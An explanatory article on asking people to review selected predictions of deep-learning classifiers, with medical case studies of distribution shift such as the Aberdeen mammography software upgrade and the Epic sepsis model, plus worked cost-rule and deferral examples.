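# Human Feedback on Selected AI Predictions as a Remedy for Brittle Deep Learning in High-Stakes Settings

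## How people can be asked about some of a model's predictions

In deep learning, a developer fits a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, to a large collection of examples. Hospitals use such networks to read scans, online platforms to moderate posts, and security teams to spot intrusions. A network can be very accurate on material that resembles its examples but much less accurate on other material. One remedy is to ask people about some of its outputs. Checking every output would take up most of the labour that the network saves, so the remedy depends on which outputs people check and how their answers are used.

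### What a classifier returns

Most of these networks are classifiers. The developer collects inputs for which the right answer, called the label, is already known, such as photographs of moles with their biopsy results. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network step by step so that its outputs match the labels more often. The trained network then assigns a label to any new photograph.

The model produces a raw score for each label, and a final step (the softmax function) turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If a photograph gets 0.85 for benign and 0.15 for malignant, the model labels it "benign", and the usual confidence score is the larger number, 0.85. Softmax guarantees only that the numbers have the form of probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a score of 0.85 are right 85% of the time. This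 has to be measured, and models are often poorly calibrated. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network of 11 million parameters to sort small photographs into ten classes. On a check set of 1,000 images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%.

A plain classifier also returns a label for any input, including a blurred photograph or a picture of a shoe. This matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For an input *x* and a correct output *y*, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines it as a difference in the joint distribution of *x* and *y*, so a shift can come from new kinds of input, a change in how common a disease is, or a change in what the same input implies about the output. *Considering the missing science of retraining and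 maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists causes in medicine, including changes in patient populations, workflow and testing protocols and, for models that read health records, changes in how staff code and document their work.

Not every shift does damage, but a brittle model loses a lot of accuracy after a change that a competent person would cope with. Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explain this with a toddler and a shape-sorting toy. If every sphere in the box is red, the child may learn that red blocks go in the round hole, and a new box with different colours exposes the mistake. In their clinical example, a sepsis model trained mostly on cases from intensive care can learn to treat the hospital unit as the warning sign. It may then underestimate the risk to a patient on a general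 ward whose blood pressure and white cell count point to sepsis.

### Withholding an answer and handing over the case

Selective prediction lets a model withhold its answer on cases where it looks unreliable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the standard definition, which combines a classifier *h*, a function *g* that assigns each input a confidence score, and a threshold τ. If *g*(*x*) is at least τ, the system returns *h*(*x*); otherwise it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system returns the model's answer. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the score is a good guide to correctness, raises accuracy on the cases the model still answers.

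Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, long before deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the procedure looks for the rule with the largest coverage that meets it. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the same scheme to AI agents that carry out office workflows.

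Sending a model's most uncertain cases to a person can make its accuracy on the rest look much better. In the simulated triage in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, accuracy was 92.4% on all cases. On the cases left to the model, it was 95.1% after the most uncertain tenth went to a dermatologist and 98.2% after the most uncertain fifth did. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that reporting only the improved accuracy leaves out the burden on the clinicians who take the other cases.

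Deferral means handing a case to a person to decide. The rule or model that picks those cases is the router, often called a rejector in the technical literature. Many authors use "selective prediction" and "deferral" interchangeably, which is harmless as long as the person would have decided anyway. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained a patient's breathing trouble, with a model's score for each. Where a score was likely to mislead, the screen showed "the model defers to you" instead, while the patient's other scores stayed visible.

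A query is a request to a person to judge one input or one model prediction. Querying is broader than deferral, since a person can also confirm or overrule an answer the model has already given, or supply a label long afterward. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, use content moderation to illustrate three ways of dividing the work between a person and a model. Under human oversight, a moderator reviews the model's prediction about a message and accepts or rejects it. Under learning to abstain, each message goes either to the model or to the moderator. Under what they call learning together, the model and the moderator correct each other over repeated rounds.

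The query budget is the number or share of cases on which people can be asked. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026), a study of network intrusion detection, fixes it at 10% of cases. An organisation can instead fix the threshold τ and let the workload vary. If the model's confidence falls after a shift, a fixed threshold sends more cases to people, while a fixed budget keeps the workload constant and lets more doubtful answers through unchecked. Neither arrangement responds if accuracy falls but confidence does not.

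### What the answer is for

The simplest way to use a person's answer is to replace the model's output on that case. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph, and her diagnosis replaces the model's in the record. This corrects the case immediately, but the model is unchanged and will make the same mistake on the next similar photograph.

An answer can also correct the model for later cases, as in active test-time adaptation, which does this during use. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) describe a model that receives a stream of images in batches, normally of 64, and request at most one label for every two batches in their main comparison. One update uses each label to raise the probability of the right class, and a second sharpens the model's predictions without labels. With no labels at all, small mistakes in the sharpening can build up over a long stream.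 *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the model's parameters fixed and stores the labels in a memory that adjusts later predictions on similar inputs. Its protocol allows a label request only after the model has answered, so the label comes too late for the person whose case prompted the query.

The remaining use is to measure how often the model is wrong. Labelling every case is expensive, so active testing, as described in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), labels a small subset of a large pool and uses it to estimate the error rate of the whole pool. The simplest version draws the subset at random. With 100 random labels and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to tell 5% from 15% but not from 7%. *Scaling Up Active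 Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) compares random selection with targeted selection, in which a second model estimates which labels would be most informative. A targeted sample needs reweighting because it does not represent the pool.

One answer can serve more than one of these purposes. Tao and Jiang's reviewers correct the cases they are shown, and their labels also help decide whether to change which cases are reviewed next. But different purposes can call for different cases. Huzaifa and colleagues' selection method makes sense for teaching a model but is an odd way to find its worst mistakes. They use their labels on batches where the model is comparatively confident, reasoning that corrections take hold better there, and then pick the single image whose prediction has drifted furthest from that of a running average of the model.

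### How to choose the cases

The usual criterion for asking a person about a prediction is low confidence. Applying it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces a confidence score. It suits what Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too crude to separate them. However, it misses wrong predictions with high scores. *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, for example, reports a brain-tumour model in which 15 of 19 errors had confidence above 0.9.

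When the worry is novelty, a router can instead select inputs by how far they lie from the training data, often using the network's internal representation of them. Such a router can work as a separate filter in front of any classifier. However, a classifier can be right about an unusual input. Tao and Jiang give the example of a legitimate shared server that looks suspicious because it connects to many machines flagged as malicious, though "benign" is still the correct verdict. A classifier can also be wrong about an input that doesn't register as unusual. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), a study of skin photographs sent in for remote diagnosis, reports that an unfamiliar but valid way of taking the picture can produce an internal representation that looks entirely ordinary, so outlier scores don't flag it and the model misclassifies it. Gogulapati found that a simple distance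 score was clearly worse than confidence at ranking errors, and that adding it to the confidence scores made the ranking worse. However, his test images contained no shift from the training data, and distance scores have the least to offer in that setting.

Disagreement requires a second reader, which can be another model, several versions of the same model, or a person. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested the use of another model on aviation safety reports, where one model read the full narrative and the other read the short synopsis. Reviewing the cases on which the two disagreed first caught more of the synopsis model's errors than starting with the least confident ones, at every review budget from 1% to 30%. In "skeptical learning", which *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) contrasts with deferral, the person instead makes the decisions and the system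 queries those that conflict with what the model has learned. Two readers who make the same mistake don't disagree, so the method depends on the readers making different mistakes.

A router can also prioritize predictions for review by predicted harm. A 10% chance of missing a melanoma should be reviewed before a 40% chance of confusing two harmless rashes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an error is, its impact, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a cost rule under which no single confidence threshold suits errors with different consequences.

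Choosing predictions at random uses no signal about which ones are likely to be wrong. It is a poor way to catch errors, but the share it finds does not depend on where the errors lie, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and a baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat. It also finds some confident errors that no score would identify.

### An invented example

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 images with 95% accuracy, making 500 errors, and a reviewer who never errs has time to check 1,000 images. A random 1,000 would contain about 50 of the errors. If half of all errors are in the 1,000 images on which the model is least confident, reviewing those instead would catch 250, five times as many for the same work.

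Now the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model's accuracy drops to 85%. Many of the new errors have high confidence, so only 15% of all errors are among the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 images | 500 | 1,500 |
| Caught by random choice of 1,000 | about 50 | about 150 |
| Share of errors in the least confident tenth | 50% | 15% |
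| Caught by choosing that tenth | 250 | 225 |
| Errors that remain after that choice | 250 | 1,275 |

The reviewer would hardly notice the shift. She found 250 errors in her pile before it and finds 225 now, so if anything the model seems slightly better, even though she now misses five times as many errors. Her pile was unrepresentative even before the shift, when the model was wrong on 25% of the images in it but only 5% of all images. A random sample of 100 images would have revealed the change, with about 15 errors instead of about 5.

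Some of the loss is unavoidable, since 1,000 queries cannot fix 1,500 errors. Rabanser and Papernot isolate that part by comparing a real selector with a perfect one, which ranks every wrong answer below every right one. Before the shift, perfect selection would leave the other 9,000 images free of error, while selection by confidence leaves them 97.2% accurate, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. After the shift, perfect selection would leave them 94.4% accurate and selection by confidence leaves them 85.8% accurate, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grows because of the ranking, not the size of the budget.

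The "before" column assumes that half the errors are in the least confident tenth of predictions, which is realistic but slightly generous for familiar data. Gogulapati's test set also has 10,000 images, and 425 of its 708 errors (60%) were among the 1,000 least confident predictions. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports overall error rates of 13.18% and 7.60% on two test sets for sentiment towards named entities, and rates of 42.22% and 33.59% in the least confident tenth, which therefore contains about 32% and 44% of the errors. The skin-lesion figures imply about 42%.

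The 15% in the "after" column has no such support, and the whole column depends on it. If the share stayed at 50%, the same reviewer would catch 750 of the 1,500 errors, and the remedy would be more useful after the shift than before. If it fell to 10%, she would do no better than if she chose predictions at random. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this kind of problem in models that read satellite images, but results from one field can't establish whether selection still finds the errors in other fields when the inputs have changed.

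## Tests of trained models on new hospitals, new machines and noisy inputs

### Why accuracy does not carry over

Like the model in the hypothetical hospital with the new scanner, real models lose accuracy when they move to a new site or when a site changes its equipment. This is partly because a network in training learns whatever helps it match the labels, including cues that only happened to go with the right answer, such as the hospital unit in AHRQ's sepsis example. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

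Pathology laboratories, which study tissue under the microscope, stain and scan it in slightly different ways. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) describes how the resulting colour differences can act as shortcuts. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers in the training data, its shade of pink predicts cancer in that data but not in slides from elsewhere. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. Most of them grouped images by hospital more clearly than by biological class. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be identified with 93–99% accuracy from the internal representations of all but one, and the classification errors were linked to the hospital rather than random.

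Even when the training data contain no obvious shortcut, many different settings of a network's parameters fit the data about equally well but can behave quite differently on other inputs, a problem called underspecification. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted one pretrained model, SAM-Med2D, to outline skin lesions in photographs. One version adjusted all of the model's parameters and another adjusted only its final stage. On clean photographs, their outlines scored 0.944 and 0.929 for overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. General disturbances such as blur and noise lowered the fully adjusted version's score by 0.029 and the other's by 0.054, a difference that was hard to predict from the clean scores.

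The remaining causes are changes at the hospital. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls a change in scanners or imaging protocols "acquisition shift" and a change in how people would label the same image "annotation shift". The Aberdeen study below describes a case of acquisition shift.

Patient mix can change within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, daily alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right, though nobody measured the model's accuracy. Right or not, the extra alerts added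 to the workload, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses reported too many.

A model's score reflects how common the disease was in its training data. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a breast cancer model on a collection in which 22.7% of the images were positive, compared with about 2% in their screening data. If such a model were perfectly calibrated on its training data, a score of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance of cancer in that data. In a population with 1.8% positives, and with nothing else changed, the same score would mean a chance of about 6%.

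### The Aberdeen mammography study

In a study published in 2023, researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial program called Mia on three years of mammograms from the regional screening service. Mia gives each woman's set of images a score between 0 and 1, and its manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had preset a recall threshold of 0.1117. The program was trained on images from machines made by four companies, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic machine that Aberdeen used. The evaluation was retrospective, so the scores affected no one's care.

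At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set, while the service had recalled about 5%. Yet Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95. This means that a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The researchers gave the manufacturer 16,204 local screens, and it returned a threshold of 0.2938. With that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on a different date on each of four machines. The researchers found from the image files that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were 8.3–13.2% on the old version and 23.8–38.6% on the new one. Mia had not changed. A change in the women who attended is also an unlikely explanation, because the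 jumps happened on different dates. Monthly recall rates for the radiologists who read the images first changed little, from 3.8–6.9% before the upgrade to 2.5–7.9% after it.

The manufacturer then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, which brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%.

| Test set: 45,444 women, 303 cancers found at screening | Women recalled | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
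| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, thresholds for each software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The lower recall rate meant missing 21 cancers that would have been caught at the preset threshold. It was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts where two readers share the work. However, Mia would have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found only between screening rounds.

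### Why the same score came to mean something else

Mia computes a score from a mammogram's pixel values and compares it with a fixed threshold. New image-processing software changes the pixels in every mammogram, so it can raise scores generally without changing their order much. The final thresholds were 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. A score of 0.35 therefore leads to a recall under the old software but not under the new.

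The Aberdeen researchers did not identify which of the upgrade's enhancements was responsible. Roschewitz and colleagues, some of whom worked for Mia's manufacturer, produced a similar effect in their own model by sharpening the images. Sharpening immediately shifted the balance between sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged).

Their repair needs no labels. It matches the distribution of scores on the new machine to that on the old one, so that a score at the 90th percentile on the new machine becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the old. About 250 cases from the new machine were enough. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE scanners this measure hardly changed, because the correction mostly reduced either missed cancers or false alarms while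 increasing the other.

The method never changes the order of the cases, so it cannot help a model that ranks them badly on the new machine. It also assumes that cancer is about as common as before. If cancer became more common, the method would lower the extra high scores as if the scanner had caused them.

Where a fixed score decides which mammograms a radiologist reads, an upgrade like Aberdeen's could triple her workload.

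### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognize early. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network, but it was also trained on past records and then used on new patients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how cases were defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics.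 The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. The model alerted on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it could not raise the AUC. The model performed worse at some other hospitals and much better at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

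In 2022, Epic replaced the model with version 2, which combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains further on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. The 2021 findings therefore no longer describe the current product, although more than 100 organizations still used the original in August 2025.

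The improvement did not make scores comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, on a scale of 0 to 100, even though both had tuned the model locally. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters across the four systems involved sepsis. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level, which makes a large distortion less likely.

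Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem at Mass General Brigham by hiding the scores from clinicians. Their version had trained on about 250,000 local encounters, and its accuracy did not drift during the five-and-a-half-month test. But measured accuracy depended on the definition of sepsis, so it can change when a hospital changes its definition, even if the model's scores stay the same. Under three official definitions, the same 198,494 encounters included 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

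### Noisy text, reworded questions and altered images

Hospital notes are full of typing errors and abbreviations. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, tested three language models trained on clinical notes by altering the test sentences in 16 ways, from swapped letters to missing words. One of the four tasks was to judge whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. ClinicalBERT was 82.4% accurate on clean text. Its accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with one altered spelling or letter case per example and 12.2 points with up to four. In one example, the misspellings "symtpoms" and "seveer" made it miss the contradiction between a sentence saying a patient had no remaining symptoms and one saying the patient was in severe pain.

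Ten people with medical training judged that 87% of a sample of the milder alterations left the text understandable and its meaning intact, so the models' performance losses count as brittleness in the strict sense. But these were older, small models that developers tuned separately for each task, so their losses are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

Those models cope well with some kinds of clutter. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models to classify 1,000 chest X-ray cases as normal or abnormal from the image and accompanying clinical text. They put each question in four equivalent wordings but did not test typing errors. In the experiment on patient history, agreement between a model's answers to the different wordings was 0.95 for GPT-5, 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.24 for the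 small open model Janus-Pro, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, but lowered the older LLaVA 1.5's from 79% to 66%.

When the researchers replaced the text with the contradictory history of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When they swapped the X-ray and kept the text, both models still scored 82%, so their answers followed the text almost regardless of the image. The test is harsh, since the text alone was enough for 83% accuracy and a wrong patient's history is worse than an ordinary slip in the notes, but records do get mixed up. Agreement between wordings remained fairly high here too (about 0.75 for both models), so a router that calls a person whenever rewordings disagree would probably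 miss many of these errors.

Cui and colleagues built a benchmark to test models on degraded images. It has 40 disturbances, each at up to five levels of severity, and 28 of them are specific to one type of medical image, such as metal streaks in CT scans. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions about clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points when the images were disturbed. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and fell by about 6 points. Both are small models from earlier generations, so these figures will date quickly. A more durable finding may be that adapting a model can make it less robust. After further training that took little compute, to locate findings in an image, the medical model MedGemma did so correctly in 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of disturbed ones.

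*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Software erased a lesion from a scan, and the model answered a question such as "Is there a polyp?" As a control, the same software painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The models reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions as present.

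That range probably overstates the failure, because the erasure was imperfect. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, still saw a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. Their readings suggest that the erasure worked best in colonoscopy, where the nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. A model with only 4 billion parameters that Gurram had trained on similarly edited images reported 1%.

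### What more data, larger models and recalibration repair

People often respond to such results by saying that the models were too small, had seen too little data or had not been adjusted to local conditions. Some evidence supports each explanation.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites an analysis of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust to differences between hospitals (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. The models also differed in other respects, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of data. Even together, standardizing the stain colours and correcting the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

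Newer methods correct directly for differences between scanners. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reduced the distance between a model's representations of the same tissue on different scanners by 16% to 38%. This correction is partial, and it applies to the representations rather than directly to the diagnoses based on them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness* (2026) instead trains the model further on matched images of the same tissue taken with several stains and scanners.

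The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Mia was trained on images from four manufacturers and still failed on an unfamiliar machine from one of them. Gurram's small model was good at detecting missing polyps, but it detected none of the 48 collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays from elsewhere. The first stage of its training had included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more such patients, it detected 53 of 100 cases in new patients, which is better but still poor.

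Rewording and irrelevant history have little effect on larger and newer models, at least on chest X-rays. The evidence does not show that scale alone makes models rely on the image when the text or the question suggests a different answer.

Local recalibration can fix a threshold that has slipped, as it did in Aberdeen. But it took thousands of local screens with known outcomes, and the manufacturer needed 35 extra cancer cases to set the threshold for the new software. The next upgrade could undo this recalibration. GEMINI, a later prospective study of breast screening, froze changes to its machines while it ran.

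Local adjustment also has to address the right cause. *The silent trial* describes a kidney ultrasound model whose performance fell steeply when its developers ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the results. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding each patient's age and the side of the kidney as inputs improved the model's AUC slightly but left the other measures unchanged. The new images also looked different from the earlier ones after identical processing, which may have mattered more.

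A hospital would ideally know the error rate before it switches a model on. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate it from labelled cases at the old hospital and unlabelled ones at the new. In one form, the expected loss at the new hospital is the average, over the old hospital's patients, of

(*p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*ₛ(*x*)) × (*D* / *π*(*x*)) × *L*.

Here *L* is the model's loss on a patient, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The first ratio is how many times as common patients with features *x* are at the new hospital as at the old one. *D* is 1 if the old hospital knows the patient's outcome and 0 if not, and *π*(*x*) is the chance that it knows the outcome for a patient with features *x*. If these patients are twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital knows the outcome for only half of its own, each known error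 among them counts four times.

The formula depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data. Patients with the same features must have the same risk at both hospitals, which fails if the hospitals define sepsis differently. Among similar patients at the old hospital, those it tested must be as likely to be ill as those it did not test. The new hospital's patients must also resemble some of the old one's, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of image that the old hospital never produced. Checking the estimate directly requires outcomes or expert labels from the new hospital.

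## The mathematics of when to ask

### The cost rule

The basic rule for deciding which cases justify a query goes back to Chow's work in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) attributes to Chow a cost-based model that assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to withholding an answer. The total penalty is lowest if the classifier withholds whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for withholding.

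To apply this to a query, let *p* be the probability that the model is right, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of asking a person and *h* the person's error rate. Using the model's answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking costs *c* every time, plus *hL* on average for the person's own mistakes. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*.

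Suppose an error costs 100, a query costs 5 and the person errs 3% of the time. Asking then costs 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8 on average, so the hospital should ask when the model's confidence is below 0.92. At a confidence of 0.90, the model's answer costs 10 on average, so asking is better. At 0.95 it costs 5, so the hospital should use the model's answer.

More serious errors raise the threshold, but never past 0.97, where the model is as accurate as the person. If an error costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.965. A query can also be too expensive to be useful. Hendrickx and colleagues note that withholding a prediction should cost less than a random guess would on average, which is half the cost of an error when there are two labels. If an error costs only 10, asking costs 5.3 and guessing costs 5, so the hospital should never ask.

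When some errors are worse than others, confidence alone can't determine when to ask, so the general form of Chow's rule replaces (1 − *p*)*L* with the lowest expected loss of any answer. Suppose a mole has a 10% chance of being a melanoma, and the losses are 100 for a missed melanoma, 4 for an unnecessary biopsy and 5 for a query. Answering "benign" has an expected loss of 10, and answering "melanoma" has an expected loss of 3.6. The model should therefore answer "melanoma" without asking, even though it is 90% confident that the mole is benign.

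This calculation assumes that *p* is the true probability. Suppose a new scanner changes the images, so that predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. The system still computes an expected loss of 5 if it doesn't ask, which is less than the loss of 8 from asking, so it does not ask. But the true expected loss of not asking is now 20.

Miscalibration causes this kind of harm only when it moves a case across the threshold. If a stated probability of 0.70 should be 0.55, the hospital asks either way. The person may also do worse on the new images. If her error rate rose to 15%, the expected loss from asking would also be 20, and the hospital would gain nothing by asking.

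Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates from data, as they are in every deep network. They prefer a method by Tortorella that sets the threshold from measured rates of true and false positives, so it does not need to treat scores as probabilities. This corrects for scores that are systematically too high or too low. However, those rates also come from past data, and a shift in the data can make them out of date.

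### Spending a fixed budget

Many organisations cannot put a price on a query, but they know how many cases their staff can review. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the problem: minimising total cost, answering as many cases as possible within a tolerable error rate, and making as few errors as possible at a given coverage. They prove that all three have the same kind of solution, which is to rank cases by the model's expected loss and withhold answers above a cut-off that depends on how the problem is stated.

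A fixed budget only needs the confidence scores to rank the cases correctly, while the cost rule also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. If every score rose but the order stayed the same, a threshold of 0.92 could send fewer cases for human review, but the least confident tenth would still contain the same cases.

However, ranking cases by the model's loss alone treats the person as equally good at every case. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) lets the person's accuracy vary too. Sending a case to her replaces the model's expected loss with hers, so the benefit is the model's expected loss minus hers. Every query uses the same amount of the budget, so the best policy is to send the cases where this difference is largest.

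Suppose there is time for one more query. On one case the model has an 80% chance of being right and the person has a 98% chance. On another, the chances are 55% and 58%. Selection by confidence would send the second case because the model is close to guessing, but so is the person. A hundred queries like the first would prevent 18 errors, and a hundred like the second would prevent 3. At the costs used above, each query costs 5 and would save 18 on the first case but only 3 on the second, so the second is not worth sending even if the reviewer has nothing else to do. Okati and colleagues' policy also leaves part of the budget unspent if the person would do worse than the model on all the remaining cases.

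Nobody knows either loss for a new case, so Okati and colleagues compute the best choices on past cases, for which they have the correct label and the person's answer. They then train a second model to imitate those choices on new inputs.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small number of others. Some of the gain came from doctors using the time they no longer spent on easy images to give the hard ones several opinions.

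The simplest version by Raghu and colleagues used only the algorithm's own uncertainty. Separate models that predicted the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors did better. As a benchmark, Raghu and colleagues ranked images using an estimate of the doctors' errors based on the correct diagnoses, which a working system would not have. The gains were much larger, which suggests that the difficulty of predicting people's errors is a large part of what limits such systems.

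### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Even if the doctor and the model both state calibrated probabilities, using whichever is more confident can be less accurate than relying on either one alone. This follows from a result that *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves about fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities from two or more agents, human or machine, into one answer to a yes-or-no question. The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. Although this is a low bar, every reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain.

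An invented example with 150 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness | Patients | Actually ill | Doctor right | Model right | Deferral rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
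| Total | | 150 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 90 of them are. She gives another 50 a probability of 0.4, and 20 of them are ill. The same is true of the model. Each is right for 120 of the 150 patients, or 80%.

Under the deferral rule, the model answers when it gives a probability of 0.9 and otherwise defers to the doctor. Together they are right about only 110 patients, or 73%, which is worse than either alone. Using the more confident prediction or averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. The doctor's 0.9 is accurate over all the patients who receive it, but it is badly wrong for the ten whose model prediction differs from the doctor's.

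In this hospital, a rule that answered "healthy" at every disagreement would be correct for 130 patients. But finding that out would require records of both sets of judgments and of the outcomes, not just the probabilities. In another hospital, most of the patients with conflicting judgments might be ill.

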